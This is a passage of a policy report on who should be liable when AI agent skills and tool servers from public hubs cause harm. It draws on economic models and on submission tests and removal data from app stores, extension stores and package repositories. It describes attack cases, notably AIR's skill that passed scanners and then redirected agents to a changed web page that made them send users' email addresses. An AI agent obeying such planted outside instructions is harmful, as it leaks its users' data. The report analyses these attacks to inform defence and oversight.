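Hubs for AI components are closer to the case where users cannot judge. ClawHub displays the result of each audit, but few users can tell how much a scanner would miss. Many victims also did not choose the component. The accounting firm's clients lose their passwords because a contractor installed a skill, and the contractor has little reason to weigh their losses as carefully as his own.

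Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, find that strict liability and negligence both lead a platform to take efficient precautions but can attract different numbers of users. When the platform is free to consumers and they are the ones harmed, strict liability attracts more of them. When bystanders are harmed, the two rules attract equal numbers.

### Publishers who rely on the hub

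Making the hub pay may weaken the care that publishers take. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models a marketplace that decides how to share liability with its sellers. The marketplace chooses to bear none, because sellers would invest less in safety if it bore some. Forcing it to share liability can help or hurt consumers, and is more likely to help when the marketplace faces competition and less likely when sellers are judgment-proof. If the marketplace can invest in screening out judgment-proof sellers, liability encourages it to do so, and the gains are larger. Zennyo also warns that rules aimed only at established marketplaces may deter new ones from entering.

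Hua and Spier describe a 2022 model by Yuta Yasui in which sellers take care in order to protect their reputations. If the platform compensates every victim, buyers care less whether a product is safe, so a good reputation earns the seller less.

This problem does not arise in their main model, where each firm is either safe or harmful and cannot change. For AI components, the disagreement therefore depends on what causes the harm. The publisher of the receipt skill was never going to take care, so making the hub liable would not have made that publisher less careful. The publisher who forgot to clean a user-supplied name before putting it into a system command might have tested the skill more thoroughly if he, rather than the hub, had to pay. A sensible rule would make the hub pay only what the publisher cannot. Publishers with money would still have that incentive to take care, but the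 rule would not strengthen the incentive from reputation, since users would still know that somebody will compensate them.

A hub that faces no liability will still set some standard, but it may be the wrong one. In a 2022 model by Tat-How Teh, which Hua and Spier summarise, a minimum quality standard makes search easier for buyers, which intensifies competition among sellers. A platform that aims mostly for transaction volume may set the standard too high, and one that aims mostly for sellers' profits may set it too low. By this reasoning, a company that runs a directory to make its agent more attractive might exclude useful components that add little to its own business, while a hub that depends on publishers' fees might admit too many components.

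### Exempting those who pass

Publishers who submit to a check may want protection from lawsuits in return. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model when the law should grant it. They assume that unsafe firms should take precautions and safe firms don't need any, but that after an accident courts sometimes hold a safe firm liable for skipping them. Fear of this mistake keeps some safe firms from operating. A regulator who classifies firms in advance can encourage some of them to operate by lowering damages for firms that appear safe.

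The regulator makes mistakes too, so some unsafe firms receive the protection. Complete exemption is right only if their activity is worth having even when they take no precautions:

b ≥ p·h

Here b is the social benefit of the activity, p is the probability of an accident at an unsafe firm that takes no precautions, and h is the harm. If the condition fails, some liability should remain. The best award is then small enough that no safe firm gives up the activity, but large enough to deter some of the unsafe firms that the regulator misjudged. Schwartzstein and Shleifer expect full exemption to be rare. They suggest that vaccines might qualify and that aircraft maintenance would not.

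A hub could apply the same test to the access a component requests. Suppose a skill for reformatting text is worth $50 to society, and a careless version has one chance in a thousand of doing $1,000 of damage. The expected harm is $1, so exempting its publisher from liability makes sense. A tool server that reads mailboxes may be worth $500, but if a careless version has a 1% chance of doing $100,000 of damage, the expected harm is $1,000, so the server's publisher should remain liable.

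The case for classifying firms in advance also requires a regulator who judges better than the courts. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that regulation alone does no better than lawsuits alone when both make the same errors, and that the regulator might do just as well by testifying at trial. An automated scan that lasts minutes will often reveal less about a skill than an investigation after a theft, so passing the scan is a weak reason to exempt anyone from lawsuits.

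Their model also assumes that firms can pay. An exemption gives an anonymous publisher whom nobody will sue no reason to submit to a check. It can attract a company with assets, but it also removes an effective deterrent against that company. In the earlier example, when publishers could pay $242 per harmful event, the hub could exclude harmful ones through its price alone. If passing the hub's check exempted them, harmful publishers would apply again, and the best available outcome would be the audit that leaves society $1.69 worse off per publisher.

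The regulator in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model sets policy to benefit society, but a hub competes for publishers. If a hub's approval ended publishers' liability without making the hub liable, the hub could attract publishers by approving everything they submit. Approval should therefore shield a publisher from lawsuits only if the hub takes over the liability or an independent party audits the hub.

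### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that independent private bodies certify developers of the most advanced models. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would publish safety and security standards and audit its developers every year. A certified developer could not be sued under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, when someone else misused its model. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdrew certification. The commission would review the certifiers and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations.

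Ball accepts that developers should be held responsible for harm they cause directly, but he objects to suits over misuse by customers. He argues that nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and that intelligence has an even wider range of foreseeable uses than a telephone. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. For example, Manus, a computer-using agent from the Chinese startup Monica AI, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball thinks that if Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

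Ball argues that any liability for misuse would in practice be strict liability for open models, a point that bears directly on model hubs. He reasons that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can always protect it more thoroughly than one that publishes the weights, so a court could always point to precautions that only the closed developer can take.

The telephone comparison is weaker for closed models. Ball's list of safeguards includes monitoring use of a model to detect illicit requests, and a developer can often do that on its own servers. Such a developer resembles a platform that can audit in Hua and Spier's model, and many of the people who misuse its AI cannot pay for the harm. Hua and Spier recommend platform liability in that situation. Developers of open models usually can't monitor use, and those who give the weights away have no price to raise. Liability could still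 make them test a model before release or withhold it, but it could not make them stop a particular user afterwards.

Under Ball's proposal, an ordinarily negligent developer would keep its exemption as long as it remained certified. By Schwartzstein and Shleifer's test, that makes sense only if its model would be worth having despite the negligence. This is plausible for a model that writes marketing copy but doubtful for one that could help someone attack a power grid. For dangerous models, reducing the damages a developer owes would work better than exempting it.

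Ball wants several competing certifiers so that they will experiment and keep costs down, but developers may choose the most lenient one. His safeguard is the commission's power to revoke licences, so the scheme still needs public officials who can recognise a bad audit. Anton Leicht worried in The Dispatch in July 2025 that private governance could keep the state from building that expertise.

The proposal's scope is partly sensible for components, because the shield would not cover a publisher who hid a line of code that steals passwords, or one whose honest mistake let an attacker in. But Ball designed the scheme for a small number of large firms, and most hobbyists could not afford annual audits.

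### Insurers as gatekeepers

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so it may check its customers more carefully than a certifier that bears no losses. But insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but many of his findings are unfavourable to insuring small publishers.

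Trout's best examples are insurers that have a few large customers and cover rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by what they find. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators formed a mutual insurer, which they own. It insures only members of an industry body that inspects plants and pressures careless operators to improve. For advanced AI, Trout proposes compulsory cover of about $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes, required only of the few developers at the frontier.

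Publishers of skills and tool servers are nearly the opposite kind of customer. They are numerous and varied, and most of the losses they cause are probably small. Insurers do little to reduce such losses because checking each customer costs too much. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He cites studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased pollution, while insurance against major spills and leaks reduced it. He expects an insurance requirement covering many developers and a wide range of harms to do little good.

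Theft and sabotage make an insurer's job even harder. Attackers change their methods, so an insurer can't easily tell which precautions will pay for themselves. When one firm improves its security, attackers may turn to another. Insurance that pays ransoms can even encourage the crime.

Liability insurers can also cut their losses without making anyone safer. Trout cites research reporting that cybersecurity insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about their customers. Under a negligence rule, an insurer with a monopoly has reason to oppose better industry practice, because courts would then expect more of all its customers. He therefore thinks insurance works best alongside clear, strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres. He would accept a shared compensation fund only alongside strict regulation, because a uniform levy gives nobody a reason to take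 care.

Cheap monitoring could make small customers worth an insurer's attention. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Agent software could similarly record which files and accounts a component accesses, although a malicious publisher would not sign up.

The hub is a more promising customer for insurers than the publisher is, because it is a single policyholder with security staff and records of past incidents. An insurer could refuse cover unless the hub checked uploads properly, much as cyber insurers now require customers to use more than a password to log in. A hub that nobody can sue has little reason to buy such a policy, so this oversight depends on making the hub liable.

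## Tests in which researchers submitted bad components for review

An insurer that covers a hub needs to know how well the hub checks uploads. One way to find out is to submit components that break the hub's rules and count how many it approves. The count gives an estimate of d, the chance that a check catches a harmful upload. The earlier examples assumed a value for d.

### Voice apps for Alexa and Google Assistant

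The fullest test of this kind predates agent skills. From April 2019 to July 2020, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted rule-breaking apps to the stores for two voice assistants, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, and reported the results in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). These apps, which Amazon called skills and Google called actions, were programs that answered spoken requests, not instructions for AI agents. Their code ran on servers that the reviewers did not inspect, so a reviewer had to judge an app by talking to it and reading what its publisher declared.

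The researchers listed 55 rules from the two companies' policies and wrote apps that each broke one. They kept the apps simple so that a reviewer could easily find the violation. Some gave the user a single fact and ended the session. Others began a story by asking for personal information in the welcome message. The violations included advertising, hate speech, false medical claims and collecting children's names. Five security researchers confirmed that each app contained a violation. Before the riskiest content, the app warned listeners that it was a test and told them how to stop. Once a store approved an app, the researchers removed the offending content and used the stores' usage data to confirm that it had affected no real users.

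Amazon approved 193 of the 234 Alexa apps, or 82%, at the first attempt. It cited privacy policy violations for 32 of the 41 rejected apps and problems with the interface for the other nine. The researchers changed the rejected apps so that a reviewer was less likely to come across the violation, then resubmitted them. Another 38 passed at the second attempt, and the last three needed three or more attempts. Google approved 148 of 381 apps, or 39%. The other 233 never passed, although the researchers made the same kind of changes.

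Google's 39% approval rate needs a correction because the researchers tested both stores against the combined list of rules. By the researchers' own labels, 49 of the apps that Google approved broke rules that only Amazon had, such as by recommending another developer's apps. Without submissions of that kind, Google approved 99 of 276, or 36%. Amazon's rate is still 100% after the same correction.

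Google's reviewers caught some violations much more often than others. They refused all 24 children's apps with content unsuitable for all ages but approved six of 15 that carried advertisements. Among apps for general audiences, they refused all ten that collected health information but approved ten of 11 that made misleading medical claims. A reviewer can hear an app ask about an illness, but needs some medical knowledge to recognise a false cure. Google's review was stricter than Amazon's, but in 2020 about half of Google's decisions arrived within an hour, while Amazon usually took up to a day.

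### Inconsistent reviewers and free retries

The same content could get different verdicts. Amazon rejected an app containing hate speech twice, first because no app may include it and then because children's apps may not, but approved it the third time. VPA Sec Lab's *Experiment Results*, the team's project page, describes two apps that told exactly the same stories. Amazon approved one and rejected the other as too violent for children.

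Reviewers normally tried fewer than three spoken exchanges with an app. On Alexa they also relied heavily on a form in which publishers declared what their apps did. An app failed if its publisher admitted a violation but would probably pass if the publisher denied it. In one case, a publisher declared on the form that a children's app collected no personal information, and reviewers approved the app even after typing full names into it.

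Publishers faced almost no penalty for rejected submissions. The researchers once submitted 20 apps from one account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all of them the same day. When Amazon rejected several submissions from one account in a single day, it took no further action. In the earlier example of a $500 theft with $10 in expected damages, a review that approves 82% of bad uploads deters the publisher only if each attempt costs at least about $400.

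Checks become less reliable when publishers can resubmit rejected components. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated a registry that runs an agent with and without each skill and admits the skill only if it improves the agent's results. The test was meant to admit a useless skill no more than 5% of the time, but a useless skill submitted 20 times got in 42.4% of the time. This fell to 2.4% when the registry counted earlier attempts and required stronger evidence for each new one. The study tested whether skills were useful, not whether they were malicious, and the remedy works only if the registry recognises resubmissions, including those from new accounts.

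### What users believed about the check

Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 203 American users, 101 of Alexa and 102 of Google Assistant. Seventy-one per cent of the Alexa users and 90% of the Google users said that they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than nine in ten in each group wanted the company to reject violators before publication rather than afterwards. Among users with children under 13, 12 of 36 on Alexa and 15 of 31 on Google Assistant tested children's apps at least half the time before enabling them.

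Hua and Spier model a platform whose users cannot see how much effort it makes. Users who trust a check that rarely stops anything are in that position, so they will not punish a lax store by leaving it. The survey had no comparison group of parents who expected no review, so it cannot show that the stores' review made parents less careful.

### Apps already in the stores

Two years later, several of the same researchers looked at apps that were already live. *SkillDetective* (Young, Liao and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that talks with voice apps and checks their text, images and audio against 52 policy requirements. The researchers ran it on 54,055 Alexa apps and 5,583 Google ones.

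| | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of rule-breaking children's apps, 2019–20 | 119 of 119 | 44 of 180 (24%) |
| Approval of other rule-breaking apps, 2019–20 | 115 of 115 | 104 of 201 (52%) |
| Live apps breaking at least one rule, 2022 scan | 6,079 of 54,055 (11%) | 175 of 5,583 (3%) |

Google's store, which had stricter review, had proportionally fewer violations than Amazon's. A rough calculation suggests that filtering could explain most of the gap. If 11% of the apps submitted to each store broke a rule, Amazon stopped none of them, and Google approved 39% of them and every harmless app, about 4.7% of Google's live apps would break a rule. The actual figure was 3.1%. Google's review may also have discouraged some bad submissions, but the two stores may have attracted different developers. Google also limited each account to 12 projects, while Amazon had no limit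 and rewarded developers for publishing more apps.

These pass rates describe how the companies reviewed apps in the past. Amazon told the researchers in 2020 that it had added certification checks, and Google said it would keep improving its process. The 2022 scan cannot show whether either company's review had improved, because it does not separate apps approved before the changes from those approved after.

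### Tool servers and agent skills

Tests of hubs for agent components have been much smaller. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) submitted one tool server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, three sites that list MCP servers. The server's documentation stated that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three sites accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The code did nothing harmful, so the label was right in one sense, but anyone who had read the documentation would have had reason to ask questions.

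The researchers then built an imitation listing site with 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. Most participants worked in software or research, but after they were told that four servers were malicious, one found all four and eight found none. Sixteen of the 20 thought the platforms should act as gatekeepers.

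The best-known test of agent skills was run by AIR, a security firm with a commercial interest in the subject. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that AIR had written a skill for building web pages, placed it in a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried, including products from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. The skill directed agents to a web page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page after people had installed the skill. Agents that followed the new version sent AIR their user's email address and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

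Nobody outside AIR has confirmed those figures, and the company benefits when open hubs look dangerous. It was launching its own marketplace when it published them, and in a September 2026 press release AIR (2026) announced $50 million in funding to sell a firewall for agents and a catalogue of pre-vetted add-ons. However, other researchers who tested automated skill scanners in 2026 also reached the central finding that the scanners can be evaded.

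Some scanners warn about outside material. *skill-authoring* (2026), an audit by the security company Snyk of one skill displayed on the hub skills.sh, gives a medium-risk warning because the skill has the agent read public web pages that could influence its behaviour. Such a warning shows users that the skill depends on something outside the package, but not what those pages will contain next month. A hub could refuse every such skill, but PromptArmor, another security vendor, found that about half of the skills it counted use outside packages or web addresses.

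### How far a pass rate can be trusted

A submission test measures how often a known violation gets past reviewers, and it needs many submissions to do this well. The test with 234 Alexa apps showed that Amazon's review in 2020 stopped almost nobody who persisted. Song and colleagues submitted only one server to three sites, so their test shows much less. If each site caught half of all such servers, independently of the others, one server would still pass all three one time in eight.

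Such a test cannot count the publishers whom review deters, because a thief who expects rejection may never submit anything. The researchers were also unusually hard to deter, since they lost only a little time with each rejection. An honest developer might have responded to the same rejection by writing the missing privacy policy, in which case some of Amazon's 41 rejections would have been useful, even though all of those apps eventually passed.

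The tests also don't measure how much harm follows from approval. Cheng and colleagues removed their violations before users could encounter them, as research ethics required. AIR did reach users, but the email addresses it collected are a poor guide to what a thief would have taken. Most of the voice apps broke rules about content or data collection, and a store that misses an advertisement in a children's story may still be good at finding code that steals passwords. Nobody sent the hubs a matching set of harmless components, so the tests don't measure false positives.

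### Approval covers one version at one moment

Even a perfect check would not have stopped AIR, because the harmful instructions did not exist when the scanners ran. Cheng and colleagues had demonstrated the same problem with a children's app for Alexa. At review it asked only for a first name, which the rules allowed. After approval they changed it to ask for a full name and other personal details. Neither Amazon nor Google required a new review when a publisher changed an app's code. During review, Amazon blocked changes to the apps it hosted, but it lifted the block on approval.

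They recommended a new review after every change, while accepting that this would slow publishing. Such a rule also works only if the hub detects the change. The sites that Song and colleagues tested stored only a GitHub address for each server, not its code, so a publisher could change the code without uploading anything to the site.

A hub can limit its approval to the exact files it examined. Chettupalli and Dingari log a cryptographic digest of each skill before its test begins, so any edited copy has a different digest and needs a new test. Their certificate also covers only the agent as its provider served it during the test. An unchanged skill may behave differently if the provider updates the model.

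Hubs can also repeat their checks. agentskill.sh's *Security Dashboard* describes a directory that continuously rescans the skills it lists. The benefit depends on the time between scans. If a hub rescans weekly and its scanner catches everything, a harmful change made at a random time goes undetected for three and a half days on average. A publisher who knows the schedule can make the change just after a scan, so that it goes undetected for the whole week. Rescanning the stored files also won't detect changes to an outside page unless the scanner reads that page too.

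The value of an approval depends heavily on the kind of component. A hub that stores a model file can make sure that users download exactly the file it checked. It can do the same for an agent skill that refers to nothing outside its folder, and the skills in Anthropic's directory are close to this case because Anthropic prohibits skills that fetch instructions from elsewhere. The publisher of a remote tool server, like that of a voice app, can change it after the review. Preventing a harmful change then depends on what the publisher stands to lose, and limiting the damage depends on how quickly the hub can remove the server.

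## Measurements of app stores, browser extension stores and package repositories

In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 phone apps whose publishers had changed them after approval. Some had passed review as puzzles or calculators and then turned into tools for financial fraud, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). AIR similarly got a single skill past the skill scanners and then changed it.

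Phone app stores, browser extension stores and package repositories, where programmers download ready-made code, have dealt with outside publishers for well over a decade. Their records cover millions of real submissions, while the researchers' tests covered a few hundred. The stores and repositories can be compared by who checks what before release, how much they refuse, how much harmful material gets through, and how long that material stays up.

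### Phone app stores

Much of what outsiders know about Apple's checks comes from the antitrust case that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought against the company in 2020. Apple's software scans each submission for malware and rule violations, and then a person examines it. According to trial documents reported in MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021), 500 reviewers handled about 100,000 submissions a week. That is 200 submissions per reviewer, or an average of 12 minutes each in a 40-hour week. AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display* quotes Apple's head of app review, Trystan Kosmynka, as saying of updates that "some take hours, some up to a minute."

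If a reviewer costs $150,000 a year, an invented figure, this labour costs about $14 per submission, compared with one dollar for the inspection in Shavell's example. By 2025 Apple was receiving about 175,000 submissions a week, so the same 500 people would have had less than seven minutes for each. Apple says that machine learning now helps its reviewers find malicious patterns and suspicious changes in updates.

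Review is only one of the iPhone's defences. The operating system confines each app to a "sandbox", where it can't reach other data unless the user grants access. Apple also requires developers to sign their code with a certificate, so it can trace malware to a registered account. Human reviewers mainly catch deception that these measures miss. They check whether an app matches its description and needs the access it requests, so they may reject a tic-tac-toe game that requests health data. Agent skills usually run without comparable confinement, so a bad skill that a hub misses can do more damage than a bad app that a phone store misses.

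Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The rejection rate was 25% in 2024, based on figures in MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). Earlier rates were higher. Cult of Mac reported trial figures of 33% for 2017, 35% for 2018 and 36% for 2019, and Kosmynka put the 2020 rate at about 40%.

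Most rejections have little to do with the kinds of harm discussed so far. Apple cited its "performance" rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, in 65% of its 2025 rejections and its safety rules in 7%. One submission can break several rules. Apple also rejected more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and more than 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Rejections for hidden or undocumented features are the closest match to the receipt skill, and they amount to about one submission in 400. A store's overall rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of the base rate, the share of submissions that are harmful.

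The number of harmless apps Apple blocks is just as hard to determine. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, but that total doesn't separate publishers who fixed a real fault from any who persuaded Apple that the reviewer was wrong. Kosmynka testified that developers appealed less than 1% of rejections and that Apple usually upheld its decision. A developer who can change a line and resubmit has little reason to appeal, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Apple's former head of app review estimated the overall error rate at around 15% in 2015, a figure that may combine harmful apps approved with harmless ones refused.

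Publishers filed 26,305 appeals in 2025 against Apple's removal of apps from its store, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6% of the number appealed. Apple says most of these removals were for illegality or fraud, but it judges the appeals itself. Few publishers used the separate complaints procedure that European Union law requires. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took four days on average to process.

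Removals give a partial view of what gets through screening. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, including 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps and 90,608 for fraud. The fraud removals equaled about 4% of the apps in the store at the end of the year. Apple's report doesn't give figures for how long the fraudulent apps had been on sale or how much their users lost.

Apple also closed 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud, and refused more than 138,000 applications to become a developer. Membership of its developer programme costs $99 a year, and one account can submit many apps. By contrast, a $99 charge for each attempt would have stopped the thief in the earlier example, who could expect $49 per attempt when the check caught 90% of bad uploads.

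Google gives less information about Google Play, its app store for Android phones. It says that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of the store and banned more than 80,000 accounts, and that it runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes. It does not give the number of submissions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rejection rate.

### Unwanted apps by source

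Researchers at the security company NortonLifeLock and the IMDEA Software Institute used records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019 to see which apps reached users' phones (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020, *How Did That Get In My Phone?*). The records often named the program that had installed each app. The researchers called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it, so the term covers aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

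| How the app reached the phone | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of distinct app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Manual installation | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
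| Web browser | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

App files from other stores were five times as likely to be unwanted as those from Google Play, but this measure gives a file with ten users the same weight as one with ten million. The table implies a smaller gap for installations, which were about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted if they came from another store.

Google's review probably explains part of the difference, but stores also attract different publishers and users. Someone looking for a pirated game can't find it on Google Play and may look elsewhere. The unwanted share was 0.7% at Amazon's store but 11.7% at Huawei's, so allowing other stores does not by itself determine the risk.

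Google Play still accounted for two thirds of unwanted installations because most installations of any kind came from it. A large hub with good screening can cause more total harm than a small one with none. Between 10% and 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in the four months, depending on how many antivirus products had to flag an app for it to count as unwanted. The devices belonged to customers of a security company, and few were in China, where other app stores are popular.

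Apple and Google can also act against software from outside their stores. Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch illicitly distributed apps in one month in 2026. Google scans apps from all sources, and in 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. An agent's developer could build in similar checks on skills that come from outside the screened hubs.

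Google is also extending identity checks to Android developers who publish outside Google Play. Google says students and hobbyists will be able to share apps with a limited number of devices without full verification. A hub could copy this arrangement so that hobbyists could still share their work but an anonymous publisher could reach only a few victims.

### Browser extension stores

Browser extensions are small programs that add functions such as ad blocking to a web browser. They resemble agent components more than phone apps do, because an extension may be able to read every page its user visits, including email and bank accounts. The largest store is Google's Chrome Web Store. According to Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024), machine-learning systems first examine each extension, and an employee then looks at its images, description and public policies. The code is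 inspected more closely only if the first results warrant it.

Google researchers measured how well an early version of this system worked in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015). They found 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of all those submitted. Their detection system caught 96.5% of malicious extensions, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Fewer than 100 extensions, about 1% of the malicious ones, escaped immediate detection, but they infected more than 50 million users and did most of the damage. A detection rate that counts every extension equally can therefore make a store look much safer than it is.

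Later studies found that malicious extensions stayed in stores much longer. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, examined 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, followed 366,617 extensions for four years. They estimated that malware stayed available for a median of 282 days after the offending version was released.

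The studies are compatible because they counted different extensions. Jagpal and colleagues counted all the malware Google detected, including what it caught soon after upload. The later researchers used daily copies of the public store, so they rarely saw malware that Google caught within hours. Together, the results suggest that the first check stops most malware, but that malware that passes it can stay in the store for most of a year.

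Google says that less than 1% of installations from the Chrome Web Store in 2024 included malware. That rate includes only the malware Google had found, and even a small share of a very large number of installations can affect many people. The malicious extensions in the study by Hsu and colleagues had a total of 280 million installations, though one person may account for several. A quarter of these extensions had more than 5,000 users each, while a quarter of the extensions with no known problem had more than 220.

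Users did not recognize the malicious extensions. More than half had no ratings, and the rest were rated about as highly as harmless ones. In Hua and Spier's terms, users of this store cannot judge the risk, so they put little pressure on Google to screen extensions more carefully.

### Repeat uploads and access requests

Google sometimes left extensions in its store that were similar to ones it had already removed. Moreno and colleagues grouped extensions that behaved alike and looked for groups in which Google had already taken down at least one. Later copies made up 86% of the extensions in those groups, and about 17,000 similar extensions were still in the store in March 2024. That total is an estimate, because the grouping method was right for 83% of the 220 pairs tested. Many wallpaper extensions also counted as violations under a rule against repetitive extensions, and these may have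 annoyed users more than they hurt them.

Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions that shared the same background code. Google removed three of them for rule violations on separate dates between January and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. One publisher still had 434 extensions in the store after 1,041 of its others had been removed for malware. Comparing every upload with past removals and holding back publishers with a record of removals would take a hub little effort, as long as publishers can't easily open new accounts.

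An extension that asks for access to all websites triggers a deeper review. Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions more often listed many specific addresses, mostly Google's own sites in different countries, perhaps to avoid that review. A quarter of malicious extensions listed at least 198 addresses, while the corresponding figure for harmless extensions was one. A hub that demands more from publishers whose components request more access should therefore judge each request by what the access allows, not by how the publisher words it.

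VirusTotal, the antivirus scanning service that also contributes to ClawHub's checks, is useful for recognising files that somebody has already identified, but it was little help with malicious browser extensions. Moreno and colleagues looked up 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and another 3% had a record but no detections.

Chrome's newer extension format requires publishers to include all of an extension's code in the package rather than fetch it from elsewhere. Anthropic's rule against skills that pull instructions from outside sources has the same purpose. Chrome's requirement makes review more meaningful, but malicious publishers have moved to the new format too. Moreno and colleagues found that 40% of the malware they examined used it, a higher share than among other kinds of removed extensions.

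### Removal in one store but not another

Microsoft's Edge browser can run most Chrome extensions and has its own store. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, looked for extensions that Google had removed for malware but Microsoft still offered. They found 11, with almost 134,000 users. These stayed in the Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome version, and some received updates. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven that were still available and malicious to Microsoft, which confirmed and removed five within a day.

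Microsoft could act fast once somebody told it, but a shared list of removals would have given it the same information a year and a half earlier. Hubs that list the same tool server have the same problem when one removes it and the others don't find out.

Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that returned to the store after Google removed them for malware. Some may have returned because the publisher had fixed them or Google had made a mistake. Between 2022 and 2024, Google repeatedly removed and reinstated an extension that let users watch Chinese videos, although the publisher had released no new version. Google removed it again in July 2024 but did not label it as malware until March 2025.

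### Extensions that turn harmful later

Browsers install new versions of extensions automatically, so an extension with many satisfied users is worth buying. The developer of The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused tabs, sold it in 2020. The extension had about two million users when Google removed it for malware in February 2021 and disabled installed copies.

A publisher can also release a harmless extension and make it malicious later. In December 2025 the security firm Koi, which sells protection against such attacks, described a group that had published Clean Master and other useful extensions and run them honestly for years. In 2024, when the extensions had about 300,000 installations, the group released an update that let it run any code in users' browsers. A longer review at first upload would have found nothing wrong.

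Google can disable an extension in every browser that has it, so removal is much more powerful there than on ClawHub. It does this for severe threats but does much less about honest mistakes. Hsu and colleagues checked extensions in which other researchers had found security flaws in 2021. Two years later, half were still in the store and vulnerable. Their publishers tended to make further mistakes but were no more likely than others to publish malware. Liability might make such publishers more careful if victims could trace their losses to the flaws.

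### Package repositories

PyPI, the main repository for Python code, and npm, its counterpart for JavaScript, let anyone with an account publish a package without prior code review, and others can install it within minutes. Many tool servers listed in the MCP Registry keep their code in these two repositories. Packages usually rely on other packages, so installing a single tool may bring in hundreds of them from publishers the user has never heard of.

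The repositories refuse almost nothing, so their users depend on malicious packages being removed. Security firms and volunteers scan new packages and report suspicious ones to the repository's staff. In its review of 2025, PyPI said it had dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day.

Those times start when somebody reports a package, which may have been available long before then. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm, Plate and colleagues studied 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and a Ruby repository, and found that they had been available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. Routine scanning has grown since then, so that figure is probably too high for recent attacks on popular packages, but it may still be accurate for packages that hardly anyone installs.

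Several of the worst recent attacks began when someone stole a trusted publisher's account. In September 2025 a fake security email tricked the maintainer of popular npm packages into giving up his login. The attackers released new versions of 18 packages that redirected cryptocurrency payments. Together, those packages had more than two billion downloads a week. Other developers noticed, and the maintainer and npm removed the bad versions within hours.

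A worm called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm the same month. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys and published what it found. If it found an npm key, it added itself to the packages the developer maintained and released new versions of them. The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 affected packages. A second version in November infected several hundred more and exposed stolen credentials in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories.

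Verifying publishers' identities would not have stopped these attacks, because the accounts belonged to real people with good reputations. Suing those people would have accomplished little, since many maintainers are unpaid volunteers and were victims themselves.

The November worm also led to a theft through the Chrome Web Store. Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, said the worm had exposed its credentials, including a key for publishing its Chrome extension. In December 2025 attackers used the key to upload a malicious version. It passed Google's review, and the thieves took about $8.5 million from users. Trust Wallet released a clean version the next day and promised to repay the victims. They had a realistic chance of compensation because a known company with assets had published the extension.

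### Waiting before installing

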